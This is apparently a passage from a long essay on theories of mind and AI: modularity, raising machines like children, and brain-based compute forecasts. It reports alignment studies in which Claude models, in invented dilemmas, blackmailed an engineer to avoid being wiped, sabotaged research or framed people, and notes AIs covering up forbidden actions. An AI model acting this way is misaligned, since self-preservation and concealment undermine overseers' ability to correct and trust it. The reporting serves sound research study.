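There is little evidence that reasoning relies on modules. Some psychologists proposed an evolved module for reasoning about social bargains, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who have trouble with this kind of reasoning also have other social difficulties. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. That suggests some common mechanisms, though modules that share parts could produce the same pattern.

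Neuroscience has confirmed that the brain has specialised parts. The stronger claim, that evolved modules make up most of the mind, is still unresolved. It is weakest on reasoning, the part Yudkowsky most needed for an argument about general intelligence.

### Cannell's universal learner

Jacob Cannell (2015) argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that LessWrong readers had absorbed the wrong theory of the brain. Much of what they knew came from evolutionary psychology and research on human error, both of which assumed evolved modules. Cannell instead described the brain as a universal learning machine that starts with a rough expectation about what kinds of mental program will work, a reward system and a learning method, and gets nearly everything else from experience.

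Cannell based part of his case on the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. At one bit per synapse, a wiring diagram would take up 12,500 gigabytes, more than 16,000 times what the genome can hold. Cannell wrote that a tiny worm's genes can specify each connection, but a large animal's can only set general rules for growing each region. To explain how a fairly uniform cortex could carry out a complicated task in the right order, he proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to direct information from one cortical area to another, somewhat like a telephone exchange.

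A reader objected that people always claim the brain works like the latest fashionable technique, and that nobody had found clear evidence of the brain learning the way artificial networks do. The networks of 2015 also needed enormous sets of labelled photographs to recognise objects, whereas people need far fewer examples, presumably because more is built in. Cannell replied that deep learning supported his theory indirectly, by showing how a simple learning rule could produce the complex, specialised circuits of the cortex, and that he had not said the brain works by deep learning. His reply is sound, and it undermines any argument that specialised circuits must be innate.

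The genome argument is weaker. A short genome can't specify every connection in the brain, but it can bias what the brain attends to, or encode a simple rule that produces a complex structure. Cannell also estimated that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind comes from culture. Even if that is right, the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. The instructions for the reward system might take up very little of the genome and still determine most of what an animal wants.

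### What happened when engineers tried it

In the same year, Tooby predicted that a general approach to AI would fail. According to his "iron law of intelligence", "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence could exist, and that adding more artificial neurons would not produce one. In his view, intelligence grows when engineers or evolution bundle together many "idiot savants", each brilliant in one small domain.

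Two years later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design for translating between languages. With modest changes, the same design now handles text, images, sound and computer code. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained one transformer, with a single set of weights, on 604 tasks that included playing video games, captioning photographs and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It was mediocre at many of them, but it did not need a separate module for each. Much of the other progress came from making networks larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and almost the same design, and it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions.

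Tooby's law is close to a real theorem that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every logically possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so learning about one can help with another. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that adding computer code to a language model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent. The law is refuted as a barrier to general AI, but a weaker form holds, since intensive training on one new task can damage a model's other skills.

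Yudkowsky's claim about the senses has fared little better. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, takes in only text and solved about 80 per cent of the problems in an American mathematical olympiad qualifying exam. Even his example of the random codes has an answer, in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues, 2017). The paper's program started from separate collections of text in different languages and represented each word by a list of numbers based on how people used it in its own language. It then rotated one language's lists until they lined up with the other's, and could translate many words without having seen a dictionary. With enough text, a program can work out which code means "hamburger" from the pattern of use alone, though a hand-made web of labels has too few links for this to work.

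Yudkowsky suggested that programmers give a young AI a specially designed sense for something simple, such as a Go board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists didn't include the rules or describe the board, but the model formed something like a sense of the board by itself, in the form of an internal record of which pieces were where. When the researchers altered that record, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

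Yudkowsky's plan required programmers to understand what senses do and build them deliberately, which language models did not need. His defenders can say that text is a kind of sense too, and he did allow for senses quite unlike human ones, including one for program code. They can add that people with eyes and ears wrote the text. Both points are fair, and they leave open whether a machine could become intelligent without any record of the perceptible world.

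Designed modularity is therefore refuted as advice to AI builders. Yudkowsky underestimated how much besides concepts an AI could learn, but his warning against writing its concepts by hand has held up very well. He argued that a hand-made concept of a butterfly would lack the richness of one learned from many messy encounters with butterflies, which is a good description of why deep learning displaced hand-coded knowledge.

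### Specialised parts that training builds

Minsky, Tooby and Yudkowsky were right that a capable mind would have many specialised parts, at least if language models are a fair test. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for such parts with a method neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. They gave 18 language models sentences and strings of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Switching off a small share of these units badly damaged performance on language tests, while switching off the same number of random units did much less harm. The researchers also searched for units that specialise in reasoning or understanding what other people think, and found them in some models but not in others.

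The models started with random weights and no language units, yet after training, damage to a small part of the network could produce a selective deficit. A neurologist who sees a similar deficit in a patient with a brain injury therefore cannot infer that evolution built the damaged area for the lost function.

Some of the learned parts are surprisingly like machinery. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway computes the approximate size of the answer, another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Yudkowsky had used addition as his example of what goes wrong when programmers leave out the lower levels of a process. Haiku's programmers also left them out, but the model learned them in training.

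A small group of neurons can handle a task almost unaided, as Arora and colleagues found with matching verbs to subjects. Still, these parts are not much like Fodor's modules. They aren't sealed off, because they read from and write to a common stream of information that runs through the network, and a neuron can belong to several groups. Parts can also compensate for the loss of others. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind disabled one layer of a language model and found that a later layer partly made up for it. Switching off a part may therefore make it look less important than it is.

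### Experts, tools and teams

Many large models contain sub-networks, misleadingly called experts, of which only a few are active for any given word. The main purpose is to save computation. Experts resemble the modules that Yudkowsky recommended, but although programmers decide how many there are, training determines what each one does. In Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, each layer has eight experts and uses two at a time. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) reports no obvious division of labour by subject. Text about biology and text about philosophy went to much the same experts, and the choice seemed to depend more on grammar and formatting.

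Tools are a better example. A language model may use a calculator, a search engine or a program that checks proofs. A calculator meets most of Fodor's requirements because it is fast, handles a narrow subject, does not expose its intermediate steps and cannot use anything except the numbers it receives. The language model controls when the calculator runs and how its answer is used. This arrangement looks quite like Fodor's picture of the mind, in which isolated, specialized systems supply a general reasoner, and much less like Tooby's, in which specialized systems also do the reasoning.

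Teams of AI agents resemble Minsky's society, since one agent may plan, another write code and a third look for mistakes. But Minsky's agents were too simple to have minds of their own, and he wanted to explain how intelligence could arise from them. The members of an AI team are often copies of the same general model with different instructions. Each copy could do the others' jobs, so dividing the work helps to organise intelligence that the model already has.

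### What modularity contributes to the risk argument

Modularity supported the argument that an AI need not share human goals. On the modular view, kindness and loyalty depend on particular mechanisms, which a machine would presumably lack. Universal learning seems to count against that argument. Cannell expected that an AI that learned from the same information as people, by a similar method, would develop a broadly similar mind.

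His own theory is less reassuring, because it treats the reward system as innate. A machine could therefore absorb all of human culture and still have a different reward system. A language model learns from the writing of both kind and cruel people and can imitate either, and its tendencies depend on the rest of its training. Neither theory of the brain settles what goals a machine would have. Modularity is irrelevant as a premise about risk because, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis shows, an intelligent machine could have alien goals whether or not the brain is modular.

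Tooby used similar ideas to argue that there was little to fear from AI. People are "motivated intelligences capable of taking action", he wrote, because evolution gave them motives along with their intelligence. The AIs of 2015 had only trivial motives and could do only a few things, such as run refineries or control a furnace. He thought the foreseeable danger was people using such machines as weapons, and that turning AIs into motivated agents "would be insane". He was right that intelligence can exist without motivation, but his reassurance depended on nobody combining the two, and developers have since built AI agents that pursue goals over many steps and act on real computer systems.

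Cannell also proposed controlling what an AI learns as a safety measure. Developers would raise new AIs in simulated worlds, beginning with worlds that had no computers, and move the well-behaved designs to more realistic ones. The plan required that the AIs never know they were in a simulation. Developers instead trained language models on vast amounts of internet text, in which AI and AI testing are common subjects, so that condition failed from the start.

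For AI safety today, it matters more whether a network's parts can be separated than whether evolution designed the brain's parts. If a dangerous skill were confined to one module, developers could find and remove it. But the parts a network learns overlap and compensate for one another. This may help explain why, in Shone and Dunlap's tests, most methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

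## Raising a machine like a child

If nearly everything in an adult mind comes from culture, as Cannell estimated, the obvious way to make a machine good is to bring it up well. Turing had proposed bringing up a machine in 1950, but his aim was to make it intelligent, and he wrote little about making it good. His reason was practical, because he thought a program able to pass for an adult might need a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand a day, and at that rate sixty people would have needed fifty years, provided they discarded none of their work.

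Turing thought a child's mind would be easier to build than an adult's. He guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build a simple child machine, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another design. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected his method to be faster, because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a remedy. Rewards and punishments would not be enough to teach the machine, just as it would be painful for a boy to learn a poem by guessing the words and being hit for every wrong guess. The machine would also need to follow instructions given in language.

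Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a blank notebook describes babies poorly, but it has held up well as a plan for machines. A language model starts out nearly blank, with short code and random weights. Its training has been less like a child's education than Turing or Good expected, because developers train it on a large part of the internet before anyone corrects it. Turing also predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is still true of AI developers.

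Goertzel wanted something closer to a curriculum, and he took it from Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, who held that children's thinking develops through four stages in a fixed order. A four-year-old who watches someone pour water from a wide glass into a narrow one usually thinks there is now more water. An eight-year-old knows the amount is the same, but may struggle with purely hypothetical questions for another three or four years.

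In 2007 Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj published a version of Piaget's stages for machines that reason with uncertain knowledge. They defined each stage by how the system chooses its next reasoning step. An infantile system follows fixed rules, a concrete one learns from experience which steps tend to work, and a formal one can reason about its own reasoning. At the last stage, called reflexive, the system can rewrite its own internal structure. Goertzel planned to teach such a system in a simulated world, with tasks like those Piaget set for babies, such as finding a hidden object. A year later he and Bugaj added stages of ethical development, based on psychologists' accounts of children's moral development.

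Later psychologists found development much less orderly than Piaget had thought. Babies look longer at events that seem physically impossible months before he believed they could understand them, and a child may be advanced at one kind of task and behind at another. Language models did not follow his order either, and could discuss hypothetical cases in philosophy well before robots could reliably tidy a room. His sequence turned out to be irrelevant to how AI developed, but the hope of teaching a machine to be good does not depend on it.

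### The detached lever

Newborn babies have no morals, yet most grow into adults who keep promises and dislike hurting people. Their parents achieve this with affection and some discipline, without knowing anything about neurons. So it seems that people who can build a machine that learns should be able to raise a decent one the same way.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, answered with the plot of an old science fiction programme. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialise to pass through asteroids. They pull off the lever that controls this and fit it to their own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled is still on the alien ship. Yudkowsky thought a kind upbringing was like this lever. It works on children because natural selection gave them machinery that responds to it. People overlook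 the machinery because every normal child has it, whereas upbringings differ and so seem to explain everything.

He supported this with the point from evolutionary biology that a conditional response is more complicated than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur in response to cold needs everything that an always furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the temperature and a link from that sense to fur growth. By the same reasoning, a machine that becomes kind if people treat it kindly needs more machinery than one that is simply kind, so programmers who can't build the simpler machine can't build the more complicated one either. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would still care only about paperclips after a loving childhood, because it would lack the machinery to respond to kindness by becoming kind.

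This is a good argument against expecting any machine to develop morals just because its owners are kind. The comparison with fur is weaker, because it assumes that someone, or evolution, has to specify each response separately. A general learning method can produce many conditional responses at once. A language model replies differently to a polite complaint and a rude one, and can do so in French or in rhyme, although no programmer wrote rules for these cases.

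### What children add to what they hear

Yudkowsky's best-known example was creole languages. Adults who share no language sometimes improvise one, called a pidgin, for trade or work. A creole is a full language that grows out of such contact and that children learn as their native language. Yudkowsky took creoles as a classic case of children producing grammar that was missing from the speech around them.

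The linguist Derek Bickerton had based this argument on Hawaii, where plantation owners brought in workers from China, Portugal, Japan and elsewhere. According to Bickerton, the workers' pidgin had little consistent grammar, and their children turned it into a creole within one generation. Creoles in distant parts of the world also share features, such as small words before the verb to mark tense. He concluded that their grammar came from an innate program.

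Few specialists now accept the strong form of that theory. Sarah Roberts studied historical records from Hawaii and found that most of the first generation born there also spoke their parents' languages, and that the creole took shape largely in the next generation. Some of the creole's constructions resemble Portuguese or Cantonese ones. Creoles elsewhere may be alike partly because many grew from the same few European and West African languages.

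A sign language that emerged in Nicaragua is better evidence for Yudkowsky. From the late 1970s, new schools there brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. The children created one, and each new group of young pupils made it more regular and complex than the signing they had learned from. Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport found something similar when they taught adults and children an invented language that used certain small words inconsistently. Adults mostly reproduced the inconsistency, while children often imposed a rule. So children add order to the language they learn from, but it is still an open question whether this requires machinery specific to grammar or only a general preference for regular patterns.

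Yudkowsky's other human example was the Soviet attempt to raise perfectly selfless citizens. Its failure is weak evidence about upbringing, since Soviet children also grew up with shortages, informers and a powerful state. Studies of twins and adopted children are more informative, and generally find that differences between ordinary families explain little of the difference in adult personality. But nearly all these families teach their children to talk and to share, and the studies can't measure the effect of what the families have in common.

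### Imitation and care

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument for language models in the online supplement to their 2025 book. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* they argue that cruelty and kindness are "oddly human things" that the human brain is predisposed to, and that an AI with a different structure and origin would respond differently to the same lessons. They cite ChatGPT's apparent readiness to lead mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis. In response to the objection that developers train these systems to imitate people, they note that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk.

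Imitating a trait is different from having it, but the difference matters for safety only where it would change behaviour. An actor who burns down the theatre while playing an arsonist does as much damage as a real arsonist. A machine that imitated a kind person in every situation, including when nobody was watching, would be safe to live with, regardless of what was happening inside it. The practical worry is that the imitation will fail in situations unlike those in training, and researchers can partly test for this.

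In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik is much more hopeful about the same comparison. She argues that people have always had to create intelligent, independent beings who share their values, namely their children. Parents pass on what earlier generations valued and also protect children while they experiment with values of their own. Gopnik thinks an AI would need some of that freedom, because people often don't know what they want, and because a truly intelligent system should be able to revise its goals when the world changes. A father looking after a baby has extended his own interests to include the baby's, rather than striking the kind of bargain between independent parties that economists and philosophers usually use to explain cooperation. Gopnik suggests that people may have to care for intelligent machines in a similar way.

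Gopnik's account partly supports Yudkowsky, since it depends on special abilities in both the child and the carer, such as understanding what others think. The approach also carries the risk that a machine, like some children, will reject the values of those who raise it. That risk is tolerable with children because one rebellious teenager can't overpower everyone else, but a machine much more capable than people might be able to.

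### Grammar from data

The claim that children need innate knowledge of grammar is older and much better supported than the argument about creoles. The American linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that children rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish the right rule from a plausible wrong one. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child could learn to move the first "is" to the front. But that rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Chomsky held that children get this right with almost no decisive examples, so something innate must guide them.

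Some of his followers concluded that no general learning method could master grammar from examples alone. Language models have refuted that, since they start training with no grammar built in and learn to form such questions correctly. But they learn from far more language than children do. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) uses an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by the age of ten. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words. Even at the highest rate, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

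A fairer test is to give a machine about as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limited entrants to 10 million or 100 million words of training data. Many of its tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round did better on its evaluation than Llama 2, which was trained on around 15,000 times as many words as the larger limit allowed.

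The winning models still had some advantages over a child. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text in that round resembled what children encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. Entrants could also run the same text through a network many times. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that a model's performance correlated strongly with the amount of computing used to train it. The organisers of that round had added a track with pictures, to imitate the way children learn words while looking at things, but no entry in it beat the organisers' baseline models. The contest dealt only with English until *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a multilingual fourth round.

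In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested Chomsky's own example by training networks only on speech addressed to children. The networks learned the surface patterns of that speech well, but the questions they formed fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) adds that researchers disagree about what a realistic collection of text for a child would contain, and about how far the tests measure knowledge of grammar. So machines can learn grammar without an innate version of it, and can learn much of it from about as many words as a child hears, but it is still undecided how children learn it.

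The first of these results matters most for the argument about upbringing. A machine can learn something as intricate as grammar from human culture without any part built for the purpose, so it might learn moral habits the same way.

### Teaching character

Some developers now try to teach those habits deliberately. Amanda Askell, who leads the Anthropic team that shapes Claude's character, told Valentine for *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026) that developers should at the very least teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". She is also the main author of Claude's constitution, which explains to the model how it should act and why.

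Anthropic found that Claude 4 models, among others, sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the AI, and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. A model might reason that it could no longer serve its goal after a shutdown. This is nearly the same as Omohundro's argument for self-protection.

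In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of training would stop this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways, then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
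| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Good examples alone did little, even though they closely resembled the test, but examples with reasons did much better. Training on the advice was by far the most efficient, although in those conversations the AI only helped a person think through a problem and faced no temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. The advice also produced the best result on a separate, broader audit, where training on dilemmas like those in the test hardly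 improved Claude's behaviour.

In another experiment, which resembled reading to a child, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on made-up stories in which AIs behave admirably. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set healthy boundaries or stayed calm. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

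The results also suggest where the bad behaviour came from. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model could not take actions. Kutasov and colleagues think that it drew on what it had read when it faced an unfamiliar situation, treated the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that an AI would not resent its makers and turn against them, as a mistreated person might, unless programmers wrote that response into it. Claude's training on human writing was apparently enough to produce blackmail, though no one programmed it to do so.

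Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to the detached lever. They trained models on documents about different specifications of how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the effect of a lesson depends on what is already inside the learner, but in this case the difference between the learners came from documents the researchers had chosen.

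Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, one on as many about AIs that behave badly, and one on neither. All three then learned mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, they scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the first two behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the average differences were not significant. This shows that good stories are not enough by themselves, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because the documents were of one narrow kind.

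Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a blunter assessment from inside Anthropic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published theirs. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had by then applied the newer methods to every main Claude model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey listed attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the recent behaviour of Claude and other AIs. Kutasov and colleagues had themselves warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

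### The dispute after deep learning

Yudkowsky was right in his central claim that upbringing works only on a learner with suitable machinery, but wrong that programmers would have to build that machinery by hand. Language models can respond to moral instruction because they have already learned from the writing of millions of people who gave, received and argued about it. He also expected unconditional kindness to be easier to program than kindness that depends on teaching. Nobody has found a way to program unconditional kindness directly, but teaching has at least produced measurable improvements.

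A fairly small amount of the right teaching sometimes changes a model's behaviour well beyond what it was taught, which partly supports those who hoped to raise a good machine. But the effect isn't reliable, and their comparison with children was misleading about the method. Developers can choose everything a model reads and start again with an identical one, which parents can't do with a child. Developers have had to rely on that control because simply showing a model good behaviour achieved so little.

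It is still unclear whether teaching can give a machine a character that holds up under pressure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned". Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would want after the same reflection, but was still very worried about future models.

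## The brain as a measure of computing power

A machine can learn what a child learns only if it has enough computing power. From the 1980s, several writers tried to work out how much is enough by measuring the brain. They reasoned that the brain does a definite amount of computing each second and that computers were getting faster at a steady rate, so they could calculate when computers would catch up. They expected human-level AI to become feasible at about that time, provided someone could write the software.

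Estimates of the brain's computing power were counted in operations, where one operation is a simple calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The totals are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros, or a hundred trillion.

### How much the brain computes

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. His calculation had four steps:

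1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such report, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 10^14 instructions a second.

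Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would have given 10^12 instructions a second. In the 1980s he had scaled by neuron count and got 10^13, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Scaling by volume also assumes that language tissue does as much computing per cubic millimetre as edge-detecting tissue, which is far from obvious. Moravec admitted that his total allowed only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that would imitate a thousand neurons at a time.

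*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals instead. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second through each synapse, and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, and rounded this to 10^17. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because many neurons seem to duplicate one another's work. He used Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end of his range.

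The result depends heavily on how often neurons fire. Suppose the brain has 10^14 synapses and each signal counts as one operation. If each neuron fires once a second, the brain does 10^14 operations a second. At 200 times a second, about the fastest a typical neuron can fire, the total is 2 × 10^16. Neuroscientists now think the average is much closer to one than to Bostrom's 100, partly because the brain could not supply the energy for a much higher rate. But a signal may count as more than one operation if a synapse or a neuron does something complicated with it.

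Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He compared Moravec's method and Bostrom's with two others. One starts from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information, and the other from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith found estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 floating-point operations per second plausible. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

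He was careful to treat such a number as an estimate of how much computing is enough, given the right software, and not as the minimum needed. Similarly, counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to cross the river, but a better builder might manage with fewer.

Carlsmith also had good reasons to treat his estimates as uncertain. He described a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, whose workings engineers know completely. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information, so they may well be missing something important about the brain too.

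### A lifetime of learning

Running a mind takes much less computation than training one. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations a second, a person's brain performs 10^24 operations over 10^9 seconds of learning, which is a little over 30 years.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second at the low precision AI uses. By this measure it matches one brain, and it would take the same 30 years to do a lifetime's computing. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. At full speed it could do a lifetime's 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. Its rate also exceeds the 10^21 operations per second that Carlsmith thought would very probably be enough.

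Training runs had passed the lifetime figure by 2022, when Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. No one considered PaLM the equal of a 30-year-old. Training xAI's later model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 lifetimes by Epoch AI's figures. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including the strongest available, on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*).

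Computers reached the brain-based estimates of the computing needed to run a mind and to train one, but human-level AI did not appear when predicted. The brain may do more computing than Carlsmith thought. Deep learning may also use each operation less efficiently than the brain does, which would fit its need for far more words than a child hears. A third possible explanation is that a baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which an estimate of one lifetime's computing leaves out.

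### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for all of this in a draft report of 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a model whose effect on the world would be at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Since nobody knew how much computing that would take, she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these figures:

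| Anchor | Typical training cost in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
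| More than any of these suggests | – | 10% |

Cotra's lifetime figure is 10,000 times the one above, mainly because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than nature's. For evolution, she assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing about as much as a tiny worm. The brain-sized networks differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change was an improvement. This is immediate when the task is predicting the next word, but it might take years when the task is running a company, and each test would require far more computing.

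Cotra combined these compute estimates with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and estimated a 10 per cent chance of such a model by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

Her median now looks too late. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traced most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system, and then assumed slower progress than the study found. Progress at the frontier of AI was much faster than on that old and fairly easy task.

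The predicted date depends heavily on how fast the useful amount of computing grows. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and the middle of Cotra's range is around 10^35, a trillion times as many. If the useful amount of computing grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, as her model implied, closing that gap takes about 22 years. At a factor of 10.7, the rate Alexander reports, it takes about 12. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, the predicted date moved from 2043 to 2030. Cotra had said that algorithms were the part she had studied least.

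### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s: a $10,000 computer does 10^13 operations a second by 2020 or 2030 | By 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 did 10^14 | Borne out |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer reaches 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by 2005 | Borne out |
| Bostrom, 1998: a supercomputer reaches 10^17 between 2015 and 2024 | Japan's Fugaku had passed it by 2020 | Borne out |
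| Bostrom, 1998: neuroscientists know enough by about 2012 for engineers to copy the brain's basic principles | They did not, and developers built powerful AI without that knowledge | Made irrelevant |
| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI in about 2010 | Nothing close | Refuted |
| Cotra, 2020: an even chance of transformative AI by 2052 | Progress has been faster than she assumed | Open, probably too late |

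The hardware forecasts did remarkably well, and the failures came from assuming that intelligence would soon follow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines with enough power to match the brain in the 2020s, but he became more cautious, and in *Rise of the Robots* he put the start of real competition with human intelligence as late as 2050. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he had only been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it had less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then.

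Bostrom was also wrong about which training method would work. He thought that backpropagation, the error calculation behind gradient descent, suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but would be too slow for large ones, and that Hebb's rule might do better. Developers have since used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of weights.

Bostrom blamed the stagnation of AI in the 1970s and 1980s on computers no more powerful than an insect's brain, and predicted that progress would resume with better hardware. This part of his argument has held up very well. Many of the methods behind deep learning were decades old but became competitive only when researchers could run them on much faster machines.

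### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that forecasts of this kind cannot work, even with careful measurements of the brain. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing the job takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the growth of computing, but they cannot measure the relevant knowledge or tell how quickly it reduces the computing required. The brain provides one data point, the amount of computing that evolution needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

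Yudkowsky compared predicting AI from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI should arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in different ways. He thought they use computation just as differently, and that people find the computing comparison convincing only because they don't know how either one computes.

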